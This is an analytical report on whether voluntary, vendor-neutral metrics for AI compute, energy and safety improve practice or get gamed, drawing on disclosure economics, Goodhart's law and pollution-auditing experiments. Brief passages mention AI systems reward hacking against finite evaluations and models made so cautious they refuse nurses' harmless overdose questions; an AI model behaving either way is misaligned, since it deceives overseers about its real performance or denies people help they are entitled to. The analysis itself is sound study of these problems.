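# Voluntary, vendor-neutral metrics for AI compute and safety: do they improve practice or get gamed?

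## What these metrics are and how they come into use

Many industries use shared metrics that no single seller owns. Appliance makers test their fridges under a shared procedure, and data-centre operators publish power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. In the past few years, researchers, standards bodies and governments have proposed similar metrics for artificial intelligence, some for the computing power that AI developers use and others for how safely they work. Participation is mostly voluntary. It is an open question whether publishing comparable numbers on compute and safety would change how AI developers work or only improve their scores.

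A new car's fuel consumption figure illustrates most of the terms used here. The figure is a metric, a number that anyone following a stated rule should arrive at, so buyers can use it to compare cars. The reporting boundary is the rule about what to count: testers include the petrol the car burns but not the energy used to make its steel. If road tax jumps above a certain figure, that figure is a threshold. Carmakers will tend to design models that come in just below it, which economists call bunching. A label, such as the coloured sticker on the car, turns the number into a grade. The steward is the body that writes the test, settles disputes about it and updates it when cars change. A manufacturer that tapes over the door gaps before the test is gaming the metric, because the reported figure improves but the owner's petrol bill doesn't fall.

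A metric is vendor-neutral when no single seller controls the organization that maintains it and the same rules apply to everyone. This condition is fairly weak, because a club of all the sellers would satisfy it.

Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model each time someone asks it something. Both use compute, or processing power, which practitioners count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the number of these operations used to produce a model, and it depends on what the person counting chooses to include. Frontier developers are the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can or will do something harmful, such as helping with a weapon, or whether it resists when a user tries to make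 it do so.

A compute count has a right answer once someone has defined what to include, but a measure of safety does not. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argues that outsiders can verify a system's narrow properties more easily than its broad ones, though society mostly cares about the broad ones. Compute, too, is of interest largely as a stand-in for something else. *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of leading developers, describes training compute as a useful proxy for a model's capability until better measures mature, and says the consortium would prefer thresholds tied to capability itself. A developer could therefore report its FLOP exactly without showing how dangerous the model is.

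### How voluntary, and who keeps the rules

Companies face varying degrees of pressure to report "voluntary" metrics. In the weakest case, a company publishes because it wants to and may stop the next year. The Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a G7 scheme in which developers describe how they manage risk, works roughly this way. Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI* reports that ministers have welcomed a revised version. A trade body can make reporting a condition of membership, so that a company that refuses loses its membership. A large customer can require the metric in a tender, so that a seller that refuses loses the contract.

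Companies may also report because they expect legislators to step in if they don't, or because they hope the eventual law will copy their format. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described early rules based on compute thresholds (CNAS, 2024). The American executive order of October 2023 required reporting for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than any model had used at the time. The EU's AI Act put additional requirements on models above 10²⁵, a threshold that three or four systems then exceeded. But the threat of legislation varies over time. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025. Companies are also unlikely to feel pressure to report from the G7 digital ministers' meeting in May 2026, where ministers acknowledged "certain risks" from AI and committed themselves to an "innovation-friendly approach", according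 to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026).

The pressure on companies to publish affects how the results should be read. When publication is a free choice, companies with bad numbers can keep quiet, so the published scores will make the industry look better than it is. Weaker performers also publish when silence would lose them a contract or prompt legislation, but they then have more reason to shade their figures.

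Stewards differ mainly in who pays them. Members' dues support an industry consortium such as the Frontier Model Forum. Subscriptions and document sales fund standards bodies, and the employers of the experts on their committees pay much of the cost of drafting. The main standards bodies for AI are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which work on AI jointly, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* describes the joint ISO/IEC effort, begun in 2017, as the most prominent, and national bodies as likely to adopt the standards it agrees on. The IEEE's standards sometimes compete with that work and sometimes complement it, and the IEEE has moved faster on some aspects.

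Taxpayers fund government stewards. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, asked NIST in *Develop Energy Transparency Standards for AI Models* (2024) to work with the Department of Energy on a recommended method for assessing the energy models use in training and inference, perhaps with specified benchmark tests and hardware. University groups depend on grants, which run out. Campaign groups rely on donations and foundations, and they tend to grade companies from outside in unsolicited scorecards.

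Each of these funding sources has drawbacks. Brundage and colleagues wrote that an open-source privacy tool backed by a single company can lose its funding or independence when that company's priorities change. A metric with a single sponsor has the same weakness, and the sponsor may also be one of the companies being measured.

### From design to revision

A metric of this sort usually passes through design, adoption, optimisation and revision. In the design stage, a small group chooses the unit and decides what to count, often before anyone outside the field is paying attention. For a model's energy use, for example, the group has to decide whether to include cooling the building and running chips that sit idle between requests. Much of the later trouble starts with decisions like these, which seemed technical at the time.

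Adoption is slow because one company's number is of little use until its rivals publish under the same rule. Early adopters are also an unrepresentative sample, since firms that already do well have the most to gain from publishing their results.

Optimisation begins when buyers, journalists or regulators start to act on the number and company staff try to improve it. Much of that work may be what the steward hoped for, but some of it will be gaming, and the two can look the same from outside. Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people use it as a target. Brundage and colleagues included a mild version of this warning in their own call for benchmarks, noting that developers will work to do well in the benchmark's setting, which may be very different from how people use the product. One partial defence is a back-check, in which a second party remeasures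 a sample of the reported results.

Stewards revise a metric to close loopholes, move a threshold that everyone now clears, or catch up with new technology. Revision makes old scores incomparable with new ones, and companies that spent money on doing well under the old rule will object. A steward funded by those companies' dues has a reason to delay it. Some metrics are never revised because their sponsors lose interest and nobody maintains the document.

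A metric can be judged by whether the score, the practice or the outcome improved, and each is harder to establish than the one before. The score is the reported figure, the practice is what engineers and managers do, and the outcome is what people wanted the metric to improve. For a model's energy use, the score might be watt-hours per response, the practice how the developer builds and runs its models, and the outcome the model's total electricity use. An improvement in one does not guarantee an improvement in the next. Better engineering may reduce the energy used per response, but cheaper responses may attract so many more users that total consumption rises. For safety, the score might be the share of harmful test requests that a model refuses, the practice a decision to retrain it or delay its release, and the outcome the number of people who come to harm. That number is very hard to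 observe when the harms are rare or have not happened yet, so the evidence often covers only the score.

Scores can also make a developer look worse when its practices have not changed. A developer that starts counting its abandoned training runs will report more compute than last year while working as before. Companies also change their practices for many reasons, so a change after a metric is introduced is weak evidence that the metric caused it, unless there is a comparison with companies the metric did not affect.

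### Two proposals for counting compute

In an opinion piece from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Krystal Jackson, Karson Elmgren, Jacob Feldgoise and Andrew Critch call for a common standard for counting compute. They observe that compute is a business resource, a heavy user of energy and a rough proxy for what a model can do, but that the industry has no accepted way to account for it. They argue that a standard would help organisations manage their compute budgets and make responsible oversight possible.

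They compare tracking compute to financial accounting. Companies follow Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP), so a firm can use several banks, combine its accounts in one set of books and show them to a lender, who can compare them with other firms' books. Large AI companies log their compute internally, and cloud providers give customers tools for tracking their usage, but each has its own method, and methods can differ between divisions of one company. This inconsistency makes compute use hard to audit.

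CSET expects four uses for vendor-agnostic accounting, by which its writers mean accounting that works the same whoever supplied the computing:

- Small companies could take up ready-made tools, and read usage reports from several cloud providers in one format. Many existing tools only estimate compute, and others work for a single vendor.
- Developers could track environmental impact properly. At present those who report on training usually leave out the runs that came before the final one, and do not consider where the electricity came from.
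- Researchers and policymakers could see who has compute and who lacks it, and decide whether to widen access.
- Companies and overseers could scale their precautions with the size of the model, which matters if large models turn out to have abilities that smaller ones lacked entirely.

NIST, ISO and the IEEE would start with the large companies that already have internal practices and turn those practices into a usable standard.

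These uses conflict more than the list suggests. A company that counts compute to control its own spending wants an accurate count. Once a regulator uses the count to decide who must do extra safety testing, the same company has an incentive to lower it by leaving out the earlier runs. Basing the standard on what the largest developers already do is practical, but it also lets the companies with the most at stake propose what gets counted.

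GAAP is a good analogy for comparability but a weaker one for trust. US securities law requires listed companies to follow GAAP and undergo outside audits, and executives can go to prison for falsifying accounts. A voluntary compute standard would provide the format without the legal obligation, audits or penalties. CSET's *Repurposing the Wheel* (2023) drew lessons for AI from workshops on standards in finance, worker safety, cybersecurity, sustainable buildings and medical devices. The same caution applies to those lessons, because regulators enforce many of the rules in at least finance, worker safety and medical devices.

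Brundage and colleagues, several of them then at OpenAI, had earlier asked for something much smaller. They similarly complained that even developers eager to make checkable claims about their hardware use had no standard way to do so, but they were less sure that a standard would work. Training often mixes numbers of different precision, and operations on 8-bit and 64-bit numbers place different demands on the hardware but count equally in a simple tally. A project may also run on several kinds of chip, or start from an existing model, in which case someone has to decide how to account for the compute used to train that model.

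So they proposed a pilot in which one or more labs would account for a single project in as much detail as they could, then report on whether others might do the same. They noted that the accounting would cost money and that it was unclear what would count as success, since a report might be useful to experts but opaque to everyone else. They declined to call for uniformly comprehensive reporting. They were optimistic mainly because a growing share of computing was in a few very large data centres, so a small number of operators could bring in a practice that covered much of the field.

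They also left open who should see the reports, since companies have commercial secrets and government labs have security concerns. One use they describe doesn't require publication. An auditor who knows how much computing power a company has can compare it with what the company reported using on the audited project, and ask what the rest was used for. The company could misstate the remainder, but it would have to account for it somehow, which is harder than making a public score look better.

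### Thirteen energy measures side by side

Several competing rules now exist for counting training compute, and even more exist for measuring energy use. According to the G7 Research Group, G7 energy and environment ministers met in Toronto on 30 and 31 October 2025 and produced an Energy and AI Work Plan. In it, the G7 (2025) agreed to promote better understanding of what AI consumes, partly by identifying voluntary initiatives to measure and report it. The French presidency then issued the G7's resulting *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (2026), dated 29 May.

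The list has thirteen entries. Five come from standards bodies, three from companies, two from mixed groups and three wholly or partly from universities. Eight cover both training and inference, four cover inference alone, and one entry gives no scope. A selection gives an idea of the spread:

| Measure | Lead | Covers | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's paper on its own AI services | Google | Inference | Wh; g CO₂e; ml of water |
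| Life-cycle analysis of Mistral Large 2 | Mistral AI | Training and inference | g CO₂e; mg antimony-equivalent; litres of water |
| EcoLogits | CodeCarbon | Inference | mWh; mg CO₂e; µg antimony-equivalent; kJ; ml of water |
| AI Energy Score | Salesforce, Hugging Face, Cohere, Carnegie Mellon University | Inference | mWh |
| Software Carbon Intensity for AI | Green Software Foundation | Training and inference | g CO₂ per functional unit |
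| ML.ENERGY | University of Michigan | Training and inference | Joules; Wh |
| IEEE P7100 | IEEE | Full life cycle | kWh; litres; g CO₂e; kg of e-waste; FLOP per job and per kWh |

Differences in what the metrics cover are a bigger problem than differences in units, since joules are easily converted to watt-hours. EcoLogits leaves out training, networking and users' devices. Mistral, the French developer, included training, measured inference for a 400-token response (a token is a short piece of text), and excluded the user's device. No conversion factor can turn figures from one method into figures from the other. A developer that used a lot of energy on training to get a model that needs little energy to run would look better under an inference-only measure. It could choose one from the thirteen measures available, though the overview contains no evidence that any developer has done this.

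Several entries also fall short of being metrics in the sense above. Google and Mistral measured themselves, so their figures are not vendor-neutral. Two of the standards bodies' documents are technical reports, meant as groundwork for later standards, and the French one, AFNOR Spec 2314, is a pre-standard. The resources column for ISO's report lists accuracy, drift and response time, none of which is a resource. Of the thirteen, only the IEEE's framework includes FLOP as an indicator, so compute in CSET's sense barely appears.

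The G7 also sorts the entries by purpose. Ten are for measurement or monitoring, and three include reporting. These three are Google's paper, Mistral's analysis, and the AI Energy Score, which has a public leaderboard and a label. The overview gives no figures on how many developers use any of the entries. AI energy measurement has seen plenty of work at the design stage, but the overview shows little sign yet of adoption.

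## What economic theory predicts when a measure is rewarded

Economists have an argument, called the unravelling result, that companies will publish comparable numbers even if no law requires it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out a version of it in 1981. Suppose five developers sell similar models whose safety rates 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on an agreed scale. Each developer knows its own rating and can prove it for free, and buyers pay in proportion to the rating they expect. If all five stay silent, buyers assume the average rating of 3, so the developer with a 5 gains by publishing. The remaining four average 2.5, so the developer with a 4 publishes too. The average drops to 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes, and then so does the one with a 2. Only the developer with a 1 stays silent, and buyers can infer its rating from that.

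If markets worked like this, a steward would only have to define the metric and make sure that claims could be checked. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the theory and evidence, Dranove and Jin (2010) note that a costly government mandate would then be unnecessary. They also list eight assumptions behind the result, many of them strong. For example, quality has to run along a single dimension, sellers have to know their own quality completely, disclosure has to be free, and buyers have to draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing.

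Unravelling, in which all but the worst developers publish, has not happened in AI so far. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades developers on how much they publish, reported that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were most opaque about their training data, their training compute, and what happens to their models after release. The index added indicators and companies that year, so the fall may overstate how much any one developer changed, but an average of 40 is still far below what unravelling would produce.

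### Where unravelling fails for AI

Publishing has a cost. Suppose it is 1.2 for each developer in the example above. The developers with a 5 and a 4 still publish, but the developer with a 3 would be left with 1.8 if it published and gets 2 by staying in the silent group. The bottom three therefore stay silent, and buyers can't tell them apart. A cost of 0.4 would not have deterred any of the developers. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) makes the general point that a cost prevents unravelling only if it is large enough that some firms would do worse by disclosing than by letting the market assume the worst about them.

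The main drawback of reporting training compute is probably what rivals could learn from the figure, rather than the work of adding up the operations. A first report also leads people to expect a second. Dranove and Jin cite a model in which a seller with good results this year withholds them because it fears having to disclose worse ones later.

Safety claims are harder to verify. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes that unravelling breaks down when information is only partly verifiable, so that some senders have no message that sets them apart. For example, a developer that thoroughly tested whether its model could help with weapons and found nothing can report that it found no serious risk, but a developer that barely looked can truthfully report the same thing.

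*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a related failure, in which the audience doesn't know how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that it has no more. If a developer publishes eight good safety results, readers can't tell whether it ran eight tests or twenty. Buyers may also doubt whether a company knows its own quality. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), summarising earlier work, explains that buyers then can't tell a company that is withholding information from one that doesn't have it. A company can fairly plausibly claim not to know its compute figures while the industry has no accepted way of counting compute. A common standard would make that claim harder to believe, which is an argument for having one even if few companies adopt it at first.

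Forcing companies to publish everything they find doesn't fully solve the problem. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to disclose the results. An AI developer that had to publish every dangerous-capability test might likewise run fewer of them.

Unravelling also depends on sceptical buyers. Stanford (2025) noted that Meta had released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model. A buyer who followed the theory would have assumed the worst about whatever the report should have covered. However, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that many people don't reason this way. In a simple game where senders could reveal or withhold private information, they revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated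 feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, so they were right to think that withholding bad news would work.

People respond to the numbers they are shown. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated market in which participants could hand decisions to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Participants who saw each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, avoided the poor systems at high rates and made better decisions. The benefit shrank as poor systems became more common. Participants who saw both numbers still handed only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% compared with handing over all of them. The researchers chose which numbers to show, so the experiment doesn't test how buyers interpret a seller's failure to disclose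 one.

AI buyers may not care enough about safety for the theory to hold. It assumes that they will pay something for every improvement in quality, but many of the people a misused model could hurt are not its customers. Publishing could even hurt the whole industry. Dranove and Jin give this as the reason every cigarette maker, including those with less harmful brands, was reluctant to disclose long-term harms. Similarly, an AI developer with the best safety record might hesitate to publish a comparison that reminds customers how often all such models fail.

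Competition can also discourage disclosure. Hotz and Xiao (2006) show in *Strategic Information Disclosure* that when products have several attributes and buyers differ in what they want, both high-quality and low-quality firms may withhold information that would cost nothing to disclose. More information can make buyers more willing to switch, which lowers prices for all firms. There are only a few frontier developers, and their models differ in many ways besides safety, so this result seems at least as relevant to them as the five-developer example.

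### Goodhart's law and its four variants

When a customer or regulator does get companies to publish a number, that number starts to affect their income, and a different body of theory applies. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the more familiar wording, about measures that become targets, and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. Campbell's law, which is closely related, holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and that the indicator will then distort the process it was meant to monitor. A safety score would therefore stop being informative under Goodhart's original wording, and under Campbell's law the safety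 work would also get worse.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a metric can fail when it is used as a target. Only one requires someone whose goals conflict with those of the person using the metric.

**Regressional.** Every imperfect score is partly noise, so picking the highest scorer partly selects for luck. Suppose a steward ranks developers by how many of 200 harmful requests their models refuse. The top developer is probably good, but probably also lucky in which requests came up. If luck and real quality vary equally across developers, one that scores ten points above average is probably only about five points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect is unavoidable with any inexact metric.

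**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when a metric that tracks the goal over the usual range stops tracking it at the extremes. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests is very likely safer than one that refuses 60%. But to get from 99% to 100%, a developer may have to make the model so cautious that it also refuses to answer nurses' questions about overdoses.

**Causal.** Two things can be correlated without one causing the other. Developers with large safety teams may publish longer safety reports because they have more to write about. If a scorecard then gives points for length, developers can lengthen their reports without hiring anyone, and length stops being a sign of a large team.

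In the **adversarial** form, the company knows the rule and acts on it for its own ends. It might train its model on the test questions, or move some computing outside the reporting boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Paying developers for each security flaw they fixed could similarly lead to more flaws, if engineers took less care to avoid them.

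A back-check with fresh questions would expose the lucky developer and the one that trained on the test, but the model that refuses nurses would pass again. To catch that model, the steward has to change the metric, perhaps by also counting refusals of harmless requests.

The damage from rewarding a measure depends on how far the score can diverge from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. If large gaps are common enough, the highest scores will mostly belong to cases where the measure is badly wrong. This suggests that a tightly defined compute count should remain more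 reliable when rewarded than a general safety score. A developer can leave only so much out of a FLOP total before the omission becomes obvious, but a model can pass every test on a list and still be dangerous in a way nobody thought to test.

### Measured and unmeasured work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents the standard model of how much effort a company will move towards a measured task and what it will neglect, which Goodhart's law alone doesn't predict. The paper's main example is a plan to pay teachers according to pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

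A simplified version has a developer choose an amount of measured effort, a, and unmeasured effort, b. Measured effort might be work on a published set of safety tests, and unmeasured effort might be looking for dangers that no test covers. The developer maximises

s·a + m·b − ½(a² + b²) − k·a·b

Here s is the reward for each unit of measured effort, in sales or reputation, and m is the strength of the developer's own reasons to do the unmeasured work, such as professional pride or fear of an accident. The squared terms make each extra unit of effort cost more than the last. In the final term, a positive k means that doing more of one kind of work raises the cost of the other, for instance because the same engineers do both, while a negative k means that it lowers that cost.

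The developer adds effort of each kind until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. That gives a = (s − km)/(1 − k²) and b = (m − ks)/(1 − k²). With m fixed at 1, a rising reward has these effects:

| Reward s | Measured effort (k = 0.5) | Unmeasured effort (k = 0.5) | Measured effort (k = −0.5) | Unmeasured effort (k = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
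| 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

When the two kinds of work compete, doubling the reward triples the measured effort and reduces the unmeasured effort to zero, even though the developer hasn't cheated and its motive for the unmeasured work is as strong as before. When each kind of work makes the other easier, the same increase in reward raises both. The effect on unmeasured work therefore depends on the sign of k, which is positive in the first case and negative in the second. In AI, it could be either. Compute records that a developer keeps for a public report might also help its engineers trace the cause of a fault, which would make k negative. Preparing for a published test might take the developer's few specialists away from open-ended testing, which would make k positive.

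Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how strong the reward should be. For a perfectly accurate measure, their formula here sets the best reward at the public value of measured effort minus k times the public value of unmeasured effort. If k is 0.5 and both are worth 1, the best reward is 0.5. If the unmeasured effort is worth 2, the best reward is zero, even though the measure has no error. They use similar reasoning to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time. The builder would hurry and take less care, and the owner couldn't measure the difference.

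An employer who learns this can lower the bonus. The steward of a voluntary metric usually can't, because customers, journalists and regulators independently decide how much a good score is worth. The steward can still change what the metric covers. Another remedy from the paper is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. In an AI company, a separate team could do the open-ended safety work, with pay that doesn't depend on any published score.

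Most real scores combine many items, and the items' weights matter for the same reason. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI benchmarks, which usually give every question equal weight. In this model, a question deserves more weight if the skill it tests is valuable to society, if developers can improve that skill with little effort, and if the result varies little by chance. Chance matters because a cautious developer won't invest in a skill when luck may decide the score.

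They then examined a widely used set of benchmark questions using small open models. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on example answers, was the cheapest way to improve the score on half of the questions. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, was the cheapest for only 14%. Equal weights would therefore steer developers towards fine-tuning, whether or not that benefited society most. Their measure of social value came from workers' preferences about AI and left out safety, so the weights they derived wouldn't suit a safety score without further work.

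The unmeasured share of the work may also be growing. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask result to AI systems, which also learn to do well on whatever their developers evaluate. It argues that as a system gets more tools, the share of its behaviour that tests cover falls towards zero. It assumes that the number of things that can go well or badly grows with the number of tool combinations, while testing grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. This may be too pessimistic if many combinations are harmless or behave alike. But an agent that can browse, write code and send email clearly has more ways to go wrong than a chatbot, and a fixed set of safety tests would cover a smaller share of them.

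### Gaming and the strength of checks

So far the developer has done only real work, though too much of it on the measured task. It can also raise its score by gaming, in an amount g. It gains s·g from this, because a faked point earns as much as a real one, and loses h·g²/2, where h is how hard the checks make gaming. The developer therefore games up to the point where g = s/h. If the reward s doubles, gaming doubles, unless h also doubles.

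In the case above where the two kinds of work compete, with h set at 2, a reward of 1 produces a reported score of 1.17, of which 0.67 is real effort and 0.5 is gaming. A reward of 2 produces a score of 3, of which 2 is real effort and 1 is gaming. Outsiders see the score more than double and may conclude that the programme is a success. Real measured work does increase, but gaming doubles and the unmeasured work stops. The money the developer wastes on gaming quadruples, because it grows with the square of the reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom remark in a footnote that an employer in this position should weaken the incentive, giving up some real effort to reduce the waste.

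Several imperfect checks can limit gaming as well as one good check. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which is about paying AI agents for tasks, proves that the rate of gaming can't exceed the chance that every check misses a false claim. If each check catches half of all false claims, the rate is at most 25% with two checks and 12.5% with three. The proof assumes that the checks are independent, but two auditors who both rely on the developer's own logs would miss the same omissions. It also assumes that a company caught making a false claim loses at least as much as it stood to gain. A voluntary programme with no penalties doesn't meet that condition, so more checking may achieve little unless the results become public and hurt the company's reputation.

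Companies can also choose who measures them. Dranove and Jin describe how bond issuers pick and pay their own rating agency, which gives the agency a reason to be generous. Even if every rater is honest, published ratings will be too high on average when sellers can collect several and show only the best. AI developers could likewise choose which of the G7's thirteen listed energy measures to publish. Competition between raters can inflate ratings further, and a rater's concern for its reputation doesn't always help. Dranove and Jin give the example of garages that test car emissions, which can attract more customers if they are known for passing cars easily.

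### Thresholds and bunching

Labels and regulations often turn a continuous score into a pass or a fail. Suppose that passing takes a score of 10 and is worth 2 to a company, and that raising a score by x points costs ½x². A company at 9 spends 0.5 to pass. A company at 8 would have to spend 2, so it would break even, and a company at 7 would have to spend 4.5, so it stays where it is. Companies between 8 and 10 therefore all move to exactly 10, which leaves a gap just below the passing score and a cluster at it. Companies at 12 have no reason to improve because they already pass, and companies at 5 have none because passing would cost them more than it is worth. If passing becomes worth 8, companies up to four points short will raise their scores to 10.

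Bunching like this shows that companies are responding to the threshold, but not whether they gained the last point by improving or by gaming the measure. They will tend to do whichever is cheaper. With a compute threshold such as the EU's, companies cluster just below the line instead. A developer could train its model a little less or leave earlier runs out of the count, and the reported total would look the same.

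A pass mark also reduces how much companies choose to reveal. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) shows that unravelling can fail when the audience has only a few possible responses. A buyer who either accepts or rejects a supplier will treat scores of 10 and 14 alike, so the better company has no reason to publish its exact result. Finer grades would make each jump smaller and weaken the incentive to bunch, but buyers would find them harder to read.

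### Who joins a programme without sanctions

Voluntary programmes may also attract the wrong members. Suppose a badge costs 1 in fees and is worth 2 to a careful company, which people already trust, and 4 to a careless one, which needs a better reputation. The careful company already follows the programme's code of conduct, while the careless one would have to spend 5 to comply. If the programme expels members who break the code, the careful company joins and gains 1, while the careless one would lose 2 and stays out. Without expulsions, the careless company can join without complying and gain 3, so it has more reason to join than the careful company does.

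Economists call this adverse selection, because the terms of the offer attract the people it is least meant for. The problem may get worse as outsiders notice who the members are. The badge then loses value, and careful companies leave once it is worth less than the fee. Dranove and Jin describe low-quality sellers who want to pass as better ones, and note that credentials from an industry body may limit this free riding on the industry's reputation. The credentials can do so only if the body turns some companies away, which is hard for a trade association that depends on members' dues.

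### What the evidence can test

These theories make predictions that people can check against the record of older metrics:

- Companies with good results should volunteer them more often than companies with bad ones. If a later mandate shows that the silent companies were no worse, then cost or secrecy kept them quiet.
- When a score becomes more valuable, reported results should improve more than independent measurements of the same thing, and the difference should shrink when checks get stronger. A field experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, offers a direct test.
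- Work that the metric leaves out should decline where it competes for the same staff and budget, and improve where the two kinds of work help each other. Testing this takes data on something that the programme doesn't score.
- Results should cluster just on the favourable side of a threshold, and the cluster should move when the threshold moves.
- Programmes that never expel anyone should attract weaker performers and do little to improve them. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme, and the ENERGY STAR label for efficient products have both run long enough to compare members with outsiders.
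- Narrow physical quantities should stay informative for longer than broad judgements of quality, because companies have less room to raise the score without doing the work.

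## Experiments on public grades and independent auditing

If the theory is right, stronger checks should narrow the gap between companies' reports and independent measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 the state's High Court has required highly polluting plants to file an annual environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

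Auditors had to visit three times a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Despite these rules, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. The sampling and laboratory work for a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, should have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants that stayed under the old system said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average.

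### Changing who pays the auditor

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to 233 of them, also chosen at random, and a central fund paid the auditors. The fee was initially a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the others earned 40,000 or 35,000.

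Near the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system without warning their auditors. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, those auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit and 73% as between 75% and 100% of it. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. So auditors had made up many of the results, and most of the bunching below the limit didn't come from plants cleaning up just enough to pass. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, perhaps because inventing a narrow pass was cheaper than documenting a very low reading. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the old system's readings were false passes.

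The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Some remained, since auditors still put 39% of the soot and dust readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year and fifteen in the second, and the same firm reported more violations under the new system. So the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest firms.

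The researchers measured emissions separately, in a survey about six months after the last audits. On average, plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the comparison group (a standard deviation is a unit based on how widely the readings vary). Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the overall difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

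The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts in pollution. The way the regulator penalized plants probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when inspectors found a plant at up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when they found one above ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed what plants did mainly where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty.

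Over the two years, auditors reported pollution about 0.10 standard deviations higher at plants under the new system, although those plants ended up cleaner. Someone who saw only the reports would have concluded that the reform had increased pollution. When a steward tightens the checks on a metric, scores will probably drop at first, and the steward will have trouble defending the change without an independent measurement.

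The four changes were introduced together, and the sample was too small to test them separately. The researchers argue that each needs the others. An auditor with higher pay and no back-checks could keep the extra money without auditing more accurately, and one who still depended on plants for work would still gain from a reputation for leniency. Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus had its own effect. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as the bonus began, but this comparison is over time and not randomised.

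The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but describe these figures as far from definitive.

### Replacing the person who reports

A steward can also arrange for measurements that don't depend on the reporter. China's central government relied on local monitoring of air pollution and suspected tampering, so it introduced automatic monitors. Cities made the switch on different days. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) uses a regression discontinuity design, with 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after automation. The air is unlikely to get much dirtier on the day a monitor is switched on, so a sudden jump in the figures points to a change in reporting.

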